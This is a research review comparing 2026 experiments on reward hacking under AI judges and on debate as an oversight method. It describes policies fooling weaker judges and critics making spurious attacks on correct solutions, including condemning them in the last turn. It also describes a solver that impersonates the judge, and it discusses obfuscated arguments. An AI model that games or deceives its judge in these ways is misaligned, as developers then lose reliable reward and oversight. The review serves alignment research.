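Kenton and colleagues describe reward hacking as worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang (2026) examined this claim in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using 12 pairings of small policies and judges, without critics. One comparison, planned in advance, was between a 3-billion-parameter judge paired with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter judge paired with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The smaller judge had the larger advantage over its policy, yet its policy fooled it 3.5 times sooner. The share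 of wrong answers it accepted rose from 27% to 86%, compared with a rise from 22% to 54% for the larger judge.

Across the 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were less deeply fooled by the end. Twelve pairings are too few to firmly separate the effect of the judge's initial accuracy from that of the gap in ability between judge and policy, and only one judge was smaller than its policy. If the pattern holds for larger models, developers should focus most on the judge's accuracy on the policy's answers, which a good critic can improve.

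### Better solutions with a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in which debate training improved the solutions but the critic learned to exploit the judge. The critic made harsh, spurious attacks on solutions whether or not they contained errors, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed with a solution, then condemned it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

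Solutions can improve under a worse judge because training compares several solutions to the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts a correct solution 80% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time, and a harsh critic lowers these rates to 30% and 10%. Most votes now reject both solutions, so the judge's verdicts are correct less often. But the correct solution still earns more reward, so training still favours it. The solver stops learning if the critic's attacks work so well that both solutions earn about the same reward.

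A falling MCC is therefore a warning, but it does not prove that the policy is getting worse. Developers who know the correct answers to some problems should also measure how often the judge ranks a wrong solution above a correct one.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the critics' behaviour.

| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
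| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Hard, with room for the policy to improve | Easier, and largely within the policy's ability at the start |
| Private reasoning | Longer | At most 768 tokens |
| Length of a critique | At most 150 words | At most 768 tokens |
| Judge's agreement with the truth | Mostly stable | Fell, mainly because it rejected correct solutions |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems, and think the easier set led the other team to weaken the policy artificially by restricting its reasoning. Easy problems may also push the critic towards false attacks. As solutions improve, the critic finds fewer real errors, so more of its reward has to come from misleading the judge, and this happens sooner on an easy set.

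The length of critiques is another likely cause. A limit of 768 tokens allows well over 500 words, and Kenton and colleagues' critics dominated when they had no limit. Speaking last does not explain the difference, because the critic also spoke last in the main Gemini experiment. Varying these conditions one at a time would show which matter most.

### When a critic helps the judge

Before training, a developer can check whether a critic is likely to help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. The strong model solved either programming problems or ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out the rule behind a set of grids. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the strong model argued for its own answer without an opponent. In the debate condition, a critic could agree or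 disagree with the answer, so it did not have to attack correct ones.

The table shows how much adding the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, a measure of verdict quality that weights correct and wrong answers equally. It also shows how often the judge did some checking of its own when its verdict was right.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Checking without critic | Checking with critic |
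|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance, and the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than a judge that saw only the answer, and the judge often summarised the critic's claims without testing them. Because both conditions failed together, we can't tell from these five pairings whether either would be enough by itself.

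*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also identifies the judge as a weak point. A protocol that works with human judges may therefore fail when a developer replaces them with a small model to save money.

Where the critic helped, it mainly reduced how often the judge accepted wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judge rejected correct answers about as often as before. Reducing wrong acceptances is more useful for training than reducing wrong rejections, because accepting a wrong answer rewards an exploit. On the programming problems, adding a second independent advocate for the solver's answer did not produce the same gain, so the benefit did not come just from giving the judge more text.

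Almost all the improvement came from the critic's first statement. Verdicts with and without the later rebuttals matched 94–99% of the time. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that a reply helped a weakened judge, but Elasky and colleagues did not train the players. A reply may become useful only after training has taught the critic to invent errors that the solver needs to rebut.

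To apply these findings, a developer could have the critic and the judge separately classify solutions with known answers. If the critic is no more accurate than the judge, or the judge repeats the critic's claims without checking them, adding a critic probably won't help.

### Whether the critic needs training

Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. But in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a safety research group, found that an untrained critic provided most of the benefit.

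The experiment used selection from many samples in place of training, which would have taken more compute. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The judge scored each solution alongside each of its critiques. To imitate a trained critic, the method gives more weight to the critiques that lower a solution's score the most. To imitate a trained solver, it then favours the solutions with the highest remaining scores and checks whether they are correct. An invented example with two solutions and two critiques shows how this works.

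| Solution | Score without a critic | With critique 1 | With critique 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Wrong | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Without a critic, selection picks the wrong solution. With a randomly chosen critique, the correct solution scores 0.70 on average and the wrong one 0.35, so selection picks the correct one. With the strongest critique of each solution, the scores are 0.65 and 0.20. Optimising the critic widens the lead but doesn't change the choice, which is one way an untrained critic could be enough.

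In the experiment, selecting harder for the judge's approval made programming solutions less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this, but optimising the critic made no measurable difference on any of the three kinds of task. The main experiment covered only 28 questions, so it could easily have missed a small benefit. A rebuttal improved accuracy on programming and on ARC puzzles but lowered it on proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. On those proofs, giving the solver more tokens to think with worked better than debate.

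Because the substitute selects solutions separately for each question, it also can't discover an exploit on one question and reuse it on the rest, as a solver can in training. Kenton and colleagues' solver did this when it learned to impersonate the judge. They also found that gains in the judge's reward carried over to new problems more fully than gains from training on known answers. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. An untrained critic may therefore cope with one round of selection but fail against a solver that has practised one exploit across thousands of problems.

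Arcadia Alignment's critic was also at a disadvantage because it could not reason privately. It often raised several false objections before finding a real error, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it. For now, a frozen critic is a sensible first baseline, but Kenton and colleagues' result is a reason not to rely on it for a long training run.

Persuading the judge remains difficult even when the critic is trained on known answers. Kenton and colleagues rewarded one critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well. They rewarded another for convincing the frozen judge of the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

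### Debates that break a claim into parts

A critique of 150 words can't cover an argument that runs to hundreds of pages. Debates about such arguments split a claim into smaller claims until the judge can check one. A dishonest player can split a false claim so that even an honest opponent can't find the faulty part. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Prover-estimator debate tries to prevent a debater from winning with a flawed argument whose error is hard to locate. A prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks the subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and the process repeats until the claim is simple enough to check. The estimator has to give accurate probabilities but doesn't have to locate the error.

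In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models as both players on questions about long reading passages and had stronger language models check the final subclaims. The estimator's penalty for each subclaim was (y − p)², where p is its stated probability and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if false. Always answering 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.25 per subclaim. A better-informed estimator can do better, since answering 0.9 gives a penalty of only 0.01 when the subclaim is true, though 0.81 when it is false.

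Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and in a sample debate its probabilities were all near 0.5. The prover's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero, and its KL divergence from the starting model hardly changed, so it had learned very little. Many subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

Guan and Hou describe the failure as structural rather than a result of small scale, but their experiment can't establish this. The main model had only 1 billion parameters, the debates were shallow, and the prover was scheduled for an update only every fifth iteration, or about 20 times in 100 iterations. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, but the larger one ran for only 120 iterations, which took four days. The results show that good incentives are not enough when the players can't write coherent subclaims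 or estimate their probabilities. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator on clean subclaims first and starting the game only once its probabilities are reliable. The experiment did not test whether the method prevents obfuscation, because the players never learned to play well enough.

### Choosing between an auditor, a verifier and a critic

The table compares the auditor that Beigi and colleagues train, the verifier in OpenAI's prover-verifier game, and Kenton and colleagues' critic.

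| | Auditor | Verifier | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The reward model's activations for a response | The problem and the written solution | The problem and the written solution |
| Where its labels come from | Good responses checked against ground truth, and probable exploits picked out by a rule | An answer key | It has none, and its reward comes from the judge's verdict |
| Whether it learns during policy training | No, it stays frozen | Only between rounds | Yes, alongside the solver |
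| How it fails | The policy moves to exploits that it misses | It accepts errors that the provers in training never tried | It persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, or fails to persuade it about wrong ones |

These experiments used different tasks and measures, so their results can't rank the three methods.

An auditor suits reward models that score conversation, advice or writing, because a padded or flattering response may contain no false statement for a critic to point out.

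A verifier is the better choice for mathematics or code with an answer key if people will have to read the solutions. If only the final answers matter, training directly on the key is simpler.

A critic can work without an answer key, but the judge must be able to check its specific objections. Google DeepMind's blog post about its experiment, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, gives the example of a coding agent that should write maintainable code as well as pass its tests. A critic could point to a block of code that the agent copied into five places, and the judge could confirm this by looking. The judge would find it much harder to confirm an objection that an essay is dull. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones on such subjective tasks, and they have tested their method only on mathematics.
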